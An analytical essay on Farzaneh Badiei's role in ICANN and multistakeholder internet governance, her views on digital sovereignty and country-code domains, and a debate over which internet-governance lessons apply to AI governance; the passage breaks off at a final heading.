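# Farzaneh Badiei on multistakeholder internet governance and its lessons for AI governance

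## What is multistakeholder internet governance, and what part has Badiei played in it?

In multistakeholder internet governance, companies, civil society, technical experts and governments make rules for the internet together. Civil society here means non-profit groups, academics and individuals who speak for users or the public. In the rival model, multilateral governance, states make the rules among themselves, by treaty or by a vote at the United Nations. Farzaneh Badiei (who also writes her name Badii) is a legal scholar who has worked in and around multistakeholder bodies since at least 2011. Her most visible role has been representing noncommercial users at the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system.

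### What there is to govern

The internet consists of separately owned networks that pass packets of data to one another. This works only if the operators agree on a few things. A domain name such as example.org has to lead to the same place wherever a user types it. A machine that others want to reach needs an IP address, a number that no other machine is using. All the machines have to follow common protocols, the technical rules for sending and reading packets.

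In *Influencing the Internet*, a report for the National Democratic Institute, Férdeline (2022) separates running this technical layer from questions about the internet's impact on society, such as content moderation, disinformation and mass surveillance. National governments and the big platforms still settle most of those questions. The multistakeholder bodies' real authority is over names, numbers and protocols.

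States never took control of much of that technical layer, partly because engineers were already running it. A keynote speech from the Internet Governance Project (2024), a research group at Georgia Tech, traced the model to two sources. One was the community of engineers that became the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes the internet's technical standards. The other was the Clinton administration's 1997 *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, whose drafters rejected top-down regulation and wanted the internet's users and builders to run the domain name system through private cross-border contracts. Domain names were a new resource, and only the US government had any authority over them. Control of IP addresses similarly went to regional registries, which are also non-profits.

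The speaker also argued, on practical grounds, that a single integrated network fragments if 193 states each assert sovereignty over it. This is an advocate's account, and the speaker admitted an awkward exception. One state did keep control, as the US government supervised ICANN until 2016.

### How ICANN makes policy

ICANN binds companies to its rules by contract. A registry runs a domain ending such as .org, a registrar sells names under that ending to the public, and both sign agreements with ICANN. The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) develops policy for these generic endings. Its 21-member Council votes in two houses, "like the US Congress or the British Parliament".

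| House | Who sits in it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted Parties | Registries | 3 |
| Contracted Parties | Registrars | 3 |
| Contracted Parties | Appointee of ICANN's Nominating Committee | 1 |
| Non-Contracted Parties | Commercial users (business, intellectual property, internet providers) | 6 |
| Non-Contracted Parties | Noncommercial users | 6 |
| Non-Contracted Parties | Appointee of ICANN's Nominating Committee | 1 |

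The twenty-first member advises without a vote. The stated purpose of the design is to keep any single interest from dominating. It gives noncommercial users real but limited power. They have six of the twenty votes, as many as the commercial users in the same house. If the two groups disagree, the Nominating Committee's appointee can decide that house's vote. The registries and registrars have a separate house with only seven votes, so the thirteen votes in the other house cannot simply outnumber them.

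ICANN's rules for adding new domain endings, which it calls New Generic Top-Level Domain Subsequent Procedures, illustrate how a policy moves from proposal to decision. Every such policy starts with an Issue Report. The GNSO Council, the Board or any of ICANN's advisory committees can request one, and according to the GNSO's manual (2026), a request from the Board or a committee does not need the Council's approval. Staff publish a preliminary report for public comment. The Council reads the final version and decides whether to proceed. If it does, it adopts a charter for a working group. According to ICANNWiki, a reference site on ICANN, the working group then writes an initial report, takes a second round of comments and sends its final report to the Council. A GNSO flow chart (2014) includes a third round of comments between the Council's recommendation and the Board's vote.

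For the new endings, the working group graded its proposals by level of agreement, and the Council approved those with "Full Consensus" or "Consensus". The Board notified the Governmental Advisory Committee of that approval on 29 April 2021, as the bylaws require, and public comment closed on 1 June 2021. The last step before the Board acted was an assessment of the practicalities. This timeline comes from *Policy Development Process* (2021), an ICANN staff briefing.

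The Board adopted recommendations from the package, then found that it needed to revisit one of them and had no formal way to do so. The Council has since put out for consultation a procedure that would let the Board reverse a recommendation it had already adopted, according to CADE's *ICANN community asked to review new process for reversing adopted GNSO policies*. By October 2026, more than five years after the Council's approval, the Board's agenda included the milestones of the 2026 round of new domain endings, as CircleID's *ICANN Board to Review New gTLD Round Milestones, Root Server Governance* reported. At ICANN's *Joint Session* (2026) between the Board and the noncommercial group, the Board member Greg DiBiase conceded that the policy had taken a long time and said the GNSO now prefers narrowly scoped working groups. A newer policy, on the abuse of domain names, had reached only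 the charter stage in January 2026, according to CADE's *ICANN briefing*.

Noncommercial users vote in the Council. They can also join working groups, submit comments and question the Board in sessions like the one in March 2026, but the Board makes the final decision. Governments have less formal power, with no vote in the Council. Their committee can request an Issue Report and give advice, and the Board informs it when a policy is on its way. The Internet Governance Project speaker described governments here as "Advisors to a private corporation", which is an unusual position for a state.

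### Standards without votes, and a forum without decisions

The IETF has no houses or seats. Participants speak for themselves rather than for their employers, and a proposal is supposed to succeed or fail on its merits. Decisions require rough consensus, meaning broad agreement that need not be unanimous, and people in the room hum to show their support. Férdeline explains that nobody has to hum for a proposal they support, but others take silence as a lack of support. In intergovernmental organisations, by contrast, silence counts as consent unless someone formally objects.

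Adoption of the resulting standard is also typically voluntary, so it helps if the people who will implement it take part in writing the specification.

The National Democratic Institute interviewed 25 specialists for Férdeline's report. He concluded that internet governance institutions have open procedures but closed cultures, in which newcomers have to be assertive and comfortable with confrontation, and the people who chair the meetings tend to share a worldview. Twenty-five insiders are a small sample, and interviews cannot show how much any standard would have changed with other people present. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that rules allowing anyone to take part will produce a diverse group of participants.

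The UN convenes the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), where governments, companies and civil society hold discussions on equal terms but make no decisions. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), member states called it the primary multistakeholder platform for discussing internet governance and counted more than 170 national, regional and youth forums that have grown up around the annual meeting. The Forum's influence is limited to reporting its conclusions to UN bodies, which the Assembly asked to take those conclusions into account.

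### From ICANN's founding to a permanent IGF

ICANN dates from 1998. In a White Paper that year, the US government planned to give up its control by 30 September 2000, but it did not do so until October 2016.

In 2002 ICANN's second president, Stuart Lynn, called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it. By then, states were preparing their own challenge at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process that met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Many governments held that only sovereign states should make public policy for the internet, and they resented that a Californian non-profit was making it under American supervision.

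According to the Internet Governance Project speaker, nobody used the word "multistakeholder" when ICANN was being set up; the term then was "privatization". Internet people borrowed "multistakeholder" between 2002 and 2005 from the vocabulary of UN summits, and governments found it more acceptable. The speaker thinks adopting it was a mistake because the word describes who takes part but doesn't specify who decides.

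WSIS ended in a compromise. The UN got the IGF, ICANN survived, and the states defined internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles". The dispute has since continued over that phrase, which a government can read as reserving public policy to states and a supporter of ICANN can read as describing partners.

Two events then made the American position hard to defend. In 2012 the US government resisted an expansion of state power over the internet in new international telecommunication regulations, while supervising ICANN itself. In 2013 Edward Snowden exposed the extent of US surveillance. Early in 2014 the Department of Commerce announced that it would stop supervising ICANN, and two years of work on ICANN's accountability followed. The handover went through despite opposition from Ted Cruz and Donald Trump.

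The UN reviewed WSIS again in 2025, in a process called WSIS+20. The General Assembly adopted the outcome on 17 December 2025 and made the IGF a permanent UN forum. DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de domain, reports in *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025* that the negotiations nearly failed. Governments objected to 55 of the 127 paragraphs, and two late drafts failed. The objectors agreed not to ask for a vote if they could first put on record that consensus did not mean agreement. The United States had signalled that it might demand a vote, but held back after a group of large American technology companies wrote to the State Department in support of the IGF.

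Russia and some governments of the Global South had wanted a separate governmental track inside the IGF, with a mandate to negotiate recommendations. That would have turned part of a discussion forum into a multilateral body. They got a milder paragraph, with a request that the IGF work on a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders".

DENIC counts the result as a gain for the multistakeholder model and notes that the outcome document has 51 references to it, compared with 22 in the Tunis text. That count is weak evidence, because non-governmental groups had no part in the final talks, and even the advisory board meant to link the two sides could not sit in as a silent observer. States thus made the multistakeholder forum permanent through multilateral talks. They also kept the old ambiguity when the UN General Assembly reaffirmed the Tunis definition and "enhanced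 cooperation", the phrase some governments had once hoped to use to create an intergovernmental council for the internet.

The Assembly promised the IGF a stable footing with appropriate staff, but it also left sustainable funding unresolved, pending a later proposal from the Secretary-General. Germany pledged one million dollars.

### Badiei's roles

Badiei came to this system through the IGF. She earned a doctorate in law at the University of Hamburg and, according to ITIF's *Farzaneh Badii*, worked at the Forum's secretariat between 2011 and 2014. She then held research posts at Syracuse University in 2015 and at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin in 2016.

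She began holding offices at ICANN soon after. ICANNWiki lists her as chair of the Noncommercial Users Constituency in 2017 and of the Noncommercial Stakeholder Group in 2018. The Stakeholder Group comprises that constituency and another for the operational concerns of non-profits, and it fills the six noncommercial seats on the GNSO Council. From 2017 to 2019 she was also executive director of the Internet Governance Project, whose 2024 keynote was an argument for rule by non-state actors. She then directed the Social Media Governance Initiative at Yale Law School, where her focus moved from domain names and IP addresses to the conduct of platforms.

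After Yale, Badiei founded Digital Medusa, a small advisory and research firm. She has also been head of outreach and engagement at the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an association of technology companies, so she has not worked only for civil society. *Farzaneh Badiei SOI*, her statement of interests for ICANN, lists technology corporations, non-profits and intergovernmental organisations among the types of client she takes on. She also declares there that she represents the noncommercial group at ICANN and reports back to it.

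In 2024 she returned to office there. In May, Ducos (2024), who led one of ICANN's standing committees, welcomed her as a permanent representative of the noncommercial group. A few weeks earlier, Badiei had presented a request on how the committee reported the jurisdictions of law enforcement agencies. Later that year she took one of the six noncommercial seats on the GNSO Council. The group's members elect these councilors to two-year terms, and under the rules in NCSG's *Elections 2026* no more than two may come from the same region of the world. Her first term ran to ICANN's annual meeting in Bali in October 2026.

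The work can be unglamorous. She joined the March 2026 session with the Board in Mumbai by video, after a night of meetings that had begun for her at 11 p.m. She spoke about a Board resolution on the system through which police and others request private data about domain name holders, and complained that the Board had recorded the interests of the people requesting the data but not those of the holders. Three months later, she attended a GNSO Council meeting for the noncommercial group and held a colleague's proxy in case his connection failed (GNSO Council, 2026).

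In April 2026 she also became a senior research fellow at The Future of Free Speech (2026), a think tank at Vanderbilt University. She leads a project there on digital sovereignty and its effects on freedom of expression. Digital sovereignty is the claim that a state or region should control the data, networks and services used in its territory.

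## What does Badiei argue about the internet, and what has she said about AI?

Badiei has published on internet governance for about a decade and has said much less about AI. No text was found in which she says who should govern AI or compares it with the internet. Many of her views on the internet concern states that claim part of it as their own.

### Sovereignty as a justification for control

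When she joined The Future of Free Speech in April 2026, Badiei said that states "and other powerful actors" use the language of digital sovereignty to justify control over speech online. The organization said her project would examine how governments invoke sovereignty when they regulate content, require companies to store data inside the country, and take control of infrastructure.

Her statement is only a few lines long and doesn't explain her reasoning, which is probably along these lines. Data on a domestic server is safer from foreign intelligence agencies but easier for local police to get. A government that runs the cables can keep the network going if a foreign supplier pulls out, but it can also switch the network off. Citizens therefore have to trust the government not to abuse these powers.

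Iran's government did abuse them in January 2026, during nationwide protests. Akbari (2026) wrote *Iran’s Case Should Put an End to Illusions About Digital Sovereignty* on the seventh day of an internet shutdown. Most mobile networks, landlines and messaging apps were also down, and Iranians could communicate only in ways the state could tolerate and monitor.

Democratic governments also connect sovereignty with limits on speech. Jacob Mchangama, who directs The Future of Free Speech, points to a speech at the Munich Security Conference in which Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, said that digital sovereignty means "what is forbidden offline is forbidden online". This is weaker evidence for Badiei's view, because applying existing law to the internet is very different from shutting it down, and the danger to free speech depends on what that law forbids.

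According to her staff profile at The Future of Free Speech, Farzaneh Badiei wants governance frameworks that put human rights ahead of state control. She described her new job as "imagining governance models that chart a different course", so in April 2026 she had yet to set out an alternative. Her earlier work on country codes is more specific.

### Who owns .ir?

Every country has a two-letter ending for domain names, such as .br for Brazil or .ir for Iran. Larsen explains in *A Stern Look at the Property Status of Top-Level Domains* that governments run some of these endings and designated private entities run the others. Governments tend to regard both kinds as theirs. Under the non-binding principles in Digital Watch's *Principles and guidelines for the delegation and administration* (2005), each government has ultimate public policy authority over its country code, and registries should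 serve the global internet community as well as the local one.

An American lawsuit tested this claim. Relatives of people who died in the Jaffa Road bus bombings of 1996 had won damages against Iran and had no other way to collect them, so they asked the courts to make ICANN hand over .ir. A district court refused, finding that District of Columbia law did not allow creditors to seize a country code. On 2 August 2016 a unanimous appeals court also refused, as CircleID's *Court of Appeals Avoids “Doomsday Effect” in Iran ccTLD Decision* (2016) reported. The judges assumed, without deciding, that a country code could be property, but they blocked the transfer because it would have harmed third parties.

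Those third parties included everyone who had registered a name under .ir, and the Internet Governance Project (2016) agreed that taking the domain away from them would be unjust. It rejected the court's other concern, that a forced transfer would damage ICANN's ability to keep the domain name system stable. The project replied that ordinary domain names change hands under ICANN's rules all the time, and that moving one country code under known rules would not disrupt the system.

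Badiei was one of the project's principals at the time and was working on a legal analysis of country codes with Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar. *Sovereignty and Property Rights* argues that a country code differs from a territory. A state is sovereign over its territory mainly because it can keep a monopoly on legitimate force there, and also because other states recognise it. A country code involves a government, an operator and ICANN, and it does not exist on the internet unless ICANN delegates it to an operator. The root, the master list of all domain endings, is a shared global resource, so whoever manages it has obligations to users everywhere and not only to the state concerned. ICANN is also a Californian non-profit, which exposes foreign operators to American civil claims. Creditors had pursued Syria's .sy and Congo's .cg through such claims.

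Mueller and Badiei (2017), in *Governing Internet Territory*, compare three models for these disputes. In the sovereignty model, the state makes the final decision. In the trustee model, the operator holds the code on the public's behalf, with ICANN as a kind of global steward. In the property model, the holder owns the delegation. Mueller and Badiei favour the property model. They argue that top-level domains have all the essential features of a property right, and that most legal scholars have merely assumed that states are sovereign over their codes. They think resistance to the property model often comes from misunderstanding the technology and economics of domain names.

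Treating the code as property would appeal to someone wary of state control, because an owner can assert a property right against a government as well as a rival company, but it also lets creditors seize the code. The families in the .ir case could take the domain only if it was property. Defenders of trusteeship also object that private ownership would weaken the position of the people who register names under the code. The property model therefore seems to need a rule to protect registrants, and the Internet Governance Project did attach one. It could accept a forced transfer as long as registrants who had done nothing to cause it did not suffer. The risk of seizure also depends on who owns the code, since a creditor of the Iranian state would presumably have no claim on one that belonged to an independent operator.

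Governments have also extended their claims of sovereignty over country codes to other names. The Internet Governance Project complained that ICANN had opened the way for governments to claim two-letter names under the new domain endings. India's code is .in, so such a claim could cover the English word "in". The governments' reasons included national security and national pride, which the project found hard to take seriously.

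### What sovereignty offers a weaker state

A government without much of a technology industry could draw the opposite lesson from the .ir case. Iran kept its country code because three American judges declined to give it away. From that government's point of view, refusing sovereignty over infrastructure leaves foreign courts and companies in control of it.

*Against cyberlibertarianism* reproduces a passage in which the writer makes this case in general terms. The writer rejects both Silicon Valley's dominance and the Chinese model, calls the present arrangement "neo-colonial", and wants countries to have authority over the digital domain so that their citizens can decide what technology for the public good would look like. Richer places have similar worries. When von der Leyen took up "tech sovereignty" in 2020, she meant Europe's ability to make its own choices by its own rules. Filterwatch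 attributes the policy to a fear that the United States and China would take over Europe's economy, and mentions a European cloud as one project meant to reduce dependence.

Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from Badiei's own work on sanctions. In a CircleID post about new domain endings, she asks readers to imagine running an organisation from a building until the landlord learns that they come from country X and immediately closes it. She writes that this happens on the internet. Another of her posts opens with a request from Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, that Amazon and Cloudflare stop serving Russian websites. In it, she warns that companies that go further than sanctions require can do devastating harm to ordinary people.

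RIPE Labs' *Farzaneh Badiei* lists more of this research. She has studied how sanctions would affect domain names in Afghanistan and how they affect content delivery networks, the servers that keep copies of websites close to users, in Russia. A longer report covers how sanctions make it harder for ordinary people, and even service providers not under sanctions, to connect to the global internet.

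Badiei takes dependence on foreign companies seriously but disagrees about how to address it. In her work on sanctions, she is concerned with people who lose access to a global network. This suggests she would rather narrow the sanctions, or stop companies from over-complying, than have each country build its own substitute. This inference is fairly safe given what she says about sovereignty elsewhere.

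National control would replace foreign control over people's internet access with control by their own government, and it was Iran's own government that cut Iranians off in January 2026. The risk is smaller where a government answers to courts and voters, and a country might reasonably accept it. Offering a domestic cloud gives people another supplier and requires no new power to block or inspect traffic. Badiei's critique applies much more strongly to laws that compel everyone to use the domestic service or let officials decide what crosses the border.

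### Company power and civil society

Badiei does not want companies to govern the internet in place of states. In CircleID's *Internet Multistakeholder Model* (2023), she wrote that ICANN was turning into "a trade association with multistakeholder theater" to legitimise its decisions. The article concerned a dispute over "DNS abuse", the misuse of domain names. In its narrow, technical sense, the term covers things like malware and phishing, but intellectual property lawyers wanted it to include infringement of their clients' rights. Badiei wanted ICANN to stay out of content altogether, because a central body with the power to take down domain names would be a global police force.

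Badiei said that abuse had not increased even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when internet use reached a new high, and that the noncommercial group asked why ICANN had to act. The lawyers still pressed for action, as did commercial security companies and a working group of ICANN's governmental committee. The registries and registrars then began negotiating new contract terms directly with ICANN. One of ICANN's councils had endorsed the talks, but they took place outside the multistakeholder process. The draft terms required registries and registrars to act promptly against abuse, and counted spam as abuse if it was used to deliver something worse. Badiei expected over-reporting because people might report spam that they suspected would carry malware later.

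Her complaint about the procedure is convincing. If two parties negotiate a rule between themselves and then ask for public comment, everyone else is consulted only after the rule has been drafted. The phrase "trade association" fits less well, because by her own account the industry gave in to outside pressure and took on duties she thought unnecessary. Some of what she calls theatre looks more like a debate that her side lost. She concedes that the 2013 contract was arguably too vague about registrars' duties for ICANN to enforce it properly. She suggests that it might have been better to work on the interpretation of that contract and rely on collective action, as in 2008 against the computer worm Conficker.

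She has kept using the process all the same. Badiei (2026) submitted a public comment to ICANN for the Noncommercial Stakeholder Group that February.

In *Trust and Safety in Domain Name Governance*, Badiei and Komaitis (2024) discuss what registries and registrars themselves do. A social media platform can delete one post or ban one user, but withdrawing a domain name affects the entire website, so even the threat of withdrawal can push a small platform into removing a page. When someone reports a site, the registrar contacts the service behind it. If the complaint goes to the registry, the registry normally asks the registrar to act, and may step in itself if the registrar does not act in time.

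Much of this enforcement relies on "trusted notifiers", organisations whose reports the companies accept because of their expertise and record of accuracy. Verisign, the largest registry, has committed to acting on every .com and .net name that the Internet Watch Foundation reports for hosting child sexual abuse material. Copyright is more contentious, and Badiei and Komaitis cite research suggesting that copyright notifiers can turn registries into regulators of content. They warn that overreliance on notifiers can lead to abuse and to capture, where one interest controls the process at everyone else's expense.

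They propose that companies consult the people these decisions affect, both when writing policies and when enforcing them. They also want companies to assess the effects on human rights together with civil society, and they name Article 19, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Research ICT Africa among the groups that could take part. Most registries and registrars do not appear to consult outsiders in this way, although the Public Interest Registry, which runs .org, has asked for feedback on its policies.

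Badiei and Komaitis use the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, where Badiei worked that year, as their template. The companies would bind themselves, and civil society would advise without the votes it has on ICANN's GNSO Council, so the arrangement would be a modest check on the power the article describes.

### From internet protocols to AI

Badiei is also sceptical of technical fixes. In *Requiem for a Dream*, Mueller and Badiei (2019) argue that human rights are mainly a political and institutional achievement. They challenge the belief, held by some scholars and policymakers, that engineers could secure these rights through the design of the internet's standards. Encryption, for example, can hide what a dissident is reading, but it cannot stop the police from arresting her.

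In *The Would-Be Technocracy*, Badiei and Fidler (2021) similarly argue against "design determinism", the view that protocols alone determine what happens to human rights. They argue that measuring a protocol's effect requires studying it in the context in which people use it.

Three years later she used a similar phrase about AI in *Between Hype and Hesitancy*, a 29 October 2024 op-ed on content moderation written with David Sullivan, executive director of the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership. Sullivan and Badiei (2024) warn against "AI determinism", the belief that AI will either rescue society from every problem or ruin everything. They complain that speculation about superintelligence and human extinction often dominates discussion of AI and online safety and obscures what AI is already doing. Companies have used automated systems against abuse since the first email spam filters,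 and AI is now fundamental to that work. Their argument is about where attention should go. They say they are not understating long-term risks, and they offer no reason to think extinction unlikely.

Their evidence comes from meetings the partnership held in 2024 with representatives of a dozen digital companies. They conclude that AI will help human moderators without replacing them, for instance by sparing them the most traumatic material and leaving them more time for difficult cases. They also think generative AI could improve moderation in languages that companies have served badly, especially if the companies invest more and disclose which languages they train their models on. They admit that AI has limitations and recommend that companies work together on good practice.

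All this is plausible, but it comes from companies describing their own operations, and the op-ed gives no error rates. The claim that people will stay in the process is a forecast, which the practices of twelve companies in 2024 could not prove or disprove.

Only one sentence of the op-ed addresses who should govern AI. Sullivan and Badiei expect that if the public knows more about how companies use AI in trust and safety, society will make better decisions about who is responsible for governing AI and how they should do it, but they do not say who that should be. Nearly three months earlier, Badiei and Komaitis had asked registries and registrars to consult outsiders, so she may well want AI companies to do the same, but she does not say so in the op-ed. In a 2023 post on ICANN, she wrote that the dispute over abuse might compel people to reconsider the multistakeholder model's relevance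 to the internet and "its associated technologies", but she did not name AI. The rest of that post gives at least as many reasons to doubt the model as to copy it.

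## Which lessons of internet governance carry over to AI, and which do not?

Others in internet governance have made the comparison with AI that Badiei has not. Komaitis, her co-author on domain names, was an early optimist about applying the field's lessons to AI. In *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* (2023), he argued that no single group could govern AI alone, and that civil society and the Global South should be involved from the start.

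Writers who debated the question on CircleID in early 2026 were less hopeful. Chris McElroy, who runs a search-marketing agency and has served in several internet governance working groups, posed 21 questions in *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, including why rough consensus should solve AI bias or existential risk if it had failed to solve DNS abuse. Charles Mok, a trustee of the Internet Society, replied in *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that the two subjects are too different to align, though he wants AI governance to share power in the way multistakeholder bodies are supposed to. Sophia Bekele, whose organisation DotConnectAfrica had fought ICANN over the .africa domain, objected in *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that Mok was holding up ICANN as a model and ignoring its record on appeals. Mok denied it, and Bekele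 cited a 2024 post in which he had called ICANN a "potential model". By March 2026 neither of them thought AI governance should copy ICANN, but they still disagreed about how badly ICANN had failed.

### What ICANN had that AI lacks

A registry's names will not work for most users without an entry in the root, so ICANN can withhold that entry from a company that breaks its rules. But a company can train a language model and sell access to it without an entry in any shared list. Mok adds that people once wanted "one world, one Internet", but hardly anyone wants a single AI for the whole world. Most users and governments would like more suppliers.

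The root also brings in money, because ICANN collects fees on domain names. Mok says this income supports open participation and the training of newcomers. Nobody collects an equivalent fee on AI models.

Mark Datysgeld, commenting under McElroy's post, sees an advantage in AI's lack of a single root like the internet's. Everyone on the internet depends on that root, so it is worth capturing. With AI, a developer who dislikes a rule can take an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), retrain it and run it elsewhere. He says a consumer graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory is enough for a wide range of tasks. This makes capture harder, but it also makes rules that civil society might want harder to enforce.

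Datysgeld's argument is weaker for the most capable models, whose developers need huge data centres. At the Internet Governance Project's 2024 workshop, Lennart Heim explored how control over computing power could let a central authority influence which AI systems get built. Datysgeld accepts that governments can reach the supply of computing power and the main distribution platforms. AI may therefore have chokepoints of its own, but states and a few companies control them.

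Incentives also differ. Voluntary adoption works for the IETF's standards because a network operator that ignores a common protocol mostly hurts itself, as its machines can no longer exchange packets with everyone else's. That reason doesn't apply to most safety rules, because a developer that skips a safety test saves time and money while other people bear much of the risk. At an IGF session in June 2025, Alejandro Pisanty, a long-time participant in these debates, asked why OpenAI, Google and Meta would "come together and agree to limit themselves".

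According to Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), Vint Cerf, who co-created the internet's basic protocols, described one area where companies do need each other. Their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, may have to exchange messages with other companies' agents, and developers are working on shared protocols for this. The IETF's way of working should suit that job well. But developers can agree on a message format without settling whether a company should release the agent.

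Finally, ICANN exists because the US government had a function that it wanted to hand over. Companies developed today's leading AI models, so no government has an equivalent function to give away. A government that licensed models or rationed chips would acquire one, and could in principle pass it to an independent body if it wanted to. Mok thinks both Washington and Beijing are moving away from this. In his view, US policy helps companies capture the government, while Chinese policy brings companies under state control, and neither leaves room for civil society.

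### Is there one thing to govern?

Milton Mueller, who wrote with Badiei about country codes, calls the concept of "AI governance" meaningless because taking it seriously would mean governing chips, data, cloud services, software and the internet all at once. At the 2024 workshop he argued that AI is just an application of machine learning, made possible by a digital ecosystem of devices, networks, data and software.

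ICANN's job is narrow. Bekele, who agrees with Mueller on little else here, says that ICANN coordinates the address book and does not tell people what to write in the letter. If AI has no clear boundary, nobody can give an AI body such a limited mandate. At the IGF session, William Drake made the related point that the existence of a technology and its problems does not prove a "functional demand" for international governance. He proposed mapping which properties of the internet apply to which uses of AI.

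Mueller's objection is strong against a general "ICANN for AI", but weaker against a narrow rule, such as one on testing the most capable models before release. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute would resist even that. He told the workshop that safety is not a property of a model, because benefits and dangers depend on how people use it and whom it affects. That seems right for software that ranks job applicants, but a developer can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks before anyone uses it to carry one out.

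### Giving civil society a seat

Noncommercial users at ICANN have formal rights, including votes. Mok concedes their participation is far from perfect and that on a cynical day he might call it decorative, but says they were at least included from the beginning.

AI governance began differently from internet governance. Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026), in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, recall that the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 were small meetings, dominated by rich countries' governments and technology companies. The Paris summit of 2025 had more civil society groups, mostly American and European. Pielemeier and colleagues consider the Indian summit of February 2026 the first with a globally representative audience, but Mok thought civil society still had too little part in it.

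Attendance may not change anything. In a submission to the UN, the IGF's policy network on AI (PNAI, 2026) described participation by underrepresented groups as "often consultative rather than influential", and blamed language barriers and a lack of money, technical capacity and access to data. Badiei's complaint about the DNS abuse negotiations shows that even groups with votes can end up commenting on a deal that others have drafted.

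That is a reason to give civil society more specific rights, such as seeing drafts early and receiving reasons when a body rejects its advice. In AI governance, civil society would also need access to evidence about the models. A noncommercial member of ICANN can read the contract under discussion, but the company that built a new model holds much of the evidence about its dangers. A seat without access to that evidence, or to an independent tester who has it, would be much less useful than a seat at ICANN.

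### Legitimacy from the bottom up

Bottom-up legitimacy is the claim that rules deserve acceptance because the people affected could help make them through an open process. Conditions for this favoured the internet's engineers, who wrote rules they would use themselves and could soon see whether they worked. In a mailing-list thread that Crépin-Leblond (2026) started by forwarding Mok's article, Pisanty recalled that many governments were not paying attention, so the technical community could test its arrangements and converge on them by about 2000.

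Governments are paying attention to AI, and it affects many people who will never build it or choose to use it. For example, an employer's software can reject a job applicant who has no idea that AI was involved. Because AI affects nearly everyone, it is much harder to say who could speak for those affected.

Speed is another problem. ICANN took more than five years to go from an approved policy to a new round of domain endings, and an AI rule that took that long would probably apply to models no longer in use. An open process could still settle things that change slowly, such as what counts as a serious incident, and leave a regulator to make urgent decisions within those terms.

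People also need a way to challenge decisions, and Bekele's cases are most useful on this point. ICANN's Independent Review Process lets a party that says it was harmed ask an outside panel whether ICANN broke its own bylaws. Bekele counts more than a dozen cases since the 2012 round of new domain endings. In her own case, the panel found that the Board had violated the bylaws, but DotConnectAfrica did not get .africa. DotConnectAfrica's lawyers had argued during the review that it had no other forum, and a court later held it to that position, so Bekele says her evidence of staff misconduct never went to trial. She also cites the company that applied for .inc, .llc and .llp, which won its review and $235,000 in fees but, she says, still did not get the endings.

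The figures are Bekele's own, and she was a party to one of these disputes. Her examples also don't support her claim that the appeals record shows the exclusion of civil society, because Amazon, the registrar Namecheap and the applicant for .inc are all businesses. They do support the narrower point that the winner of an appeal has little reason to trust the process if a panel can find a violation and the decision still stands. Bekele wants any AI institution to have a forum that can examine staff conduct as well as board decisions.

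Pielemeier and colleagues draw a more favourable lesson from WSIS, which they praise for avoiding a global treaty and leaving countries room to adapt its principles. They also fault it for producing few tangible results. The two are probably connected, since governments more readily accept principles that commit them to very little. They propose asking every sector for commitments at the UN's AI meetings and tracking progress in public.

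### Keeping states from taking control

Private operators and cross-border contracts kept much of the internet, but never all of it, out of states' control. Bekele says ICANN advised the African Union to join its Governmental Advisory Committee and oppose her application for a domain from there. If so, governments without a vote on policy could still strongly influence who got a domain. The African Union could reply that it had a better claim to speak for Africa than a single applicant.

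States have a larger role in AI governance than in internet governance. At the 2024 workshop, Laura DeNardis of Georgetown University warned that countries were using the AI debate for geopolitical ends and letting multilateralism gain ground on multistakeholder governance. Many countries also see sovereignty over AI as good. Mok observes that "internet sovereignty" makes people think of shutdowns, while "AI sovereignty" suggests autonomy and the protection of local languages.

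Government control of AI can still threaten speech. Anzabi, Badiei's colleague at The Future of Free Speech, gives two examples in *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression* (2026). After Google's Gemini gave unflattering answers about India's prime minister in February 2024, the government issued an advisory requiring AI models to get clearance before launch. In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked content from the chatbot Grok for insulting President Erdoğan. These cases resemble the use of sovereignty that Badiei criticises, but the argument about AI is Anzabi's.

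Keeping states out altogether would remove the only actors that can compel a developer to follow a costly rule. Pisanty compares AI companies to the tobacco industry. He argues that powerful companies first deny the problem, then deny responsibility for it, accept mild regulation only when they fear something worse, and afterwards try to weaken or capture the regulator. Voluntary rules therefore work partly because companies fear the state, and even ICANN developed under US government supervision.

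A more useful version of the lesson would limit what states may do. Anzabi proposes the test in Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, under which a restriction on expression must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and be necessary for that aim. A requirement to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon could probably pass this test, but requiring advance approval for chatbots because one had criticised a politician would be hard to justify under it.

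### Keeping industry from taking control

Businesses at ICANN want different things. Trademark owners, for example, want registrars to police names more strictly, while registrars would rather avoid the cost. The voting houses make use of these divisions, but they gave little protection in the DNS abuse talks that Badiei criticised, because those talks bypassed them.

AI developers compete too, but they share an interest in avoiding expensive obligations. They also have most of the computing power and know their own models best. Strict rules can also benefit the biggest companies. McElroy, a former building contractor, recalls that Philadelphia once had to let anyone bid for federally funded repairs. The city complied but made the winners wait a year for payment, which only large companies could afford. An AI law with heavy compliance costs could favour large companies in the same way, and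 Datysgeld agrees that it might.

Excluding the companies would leave rule-makers ignorant of the technology, but companies could give evidence without voting on the rules that bind them. This would depart from ICANN, where registries and registrars have their own voting house. It would be closer to ordinary regulation, which some people at the IGF session thought was the better source of lessons for AI. Andrew Campling, an internet standards specialist, recommended studying the failures of social media governance and imposing a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm.

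### Geneva and Paris

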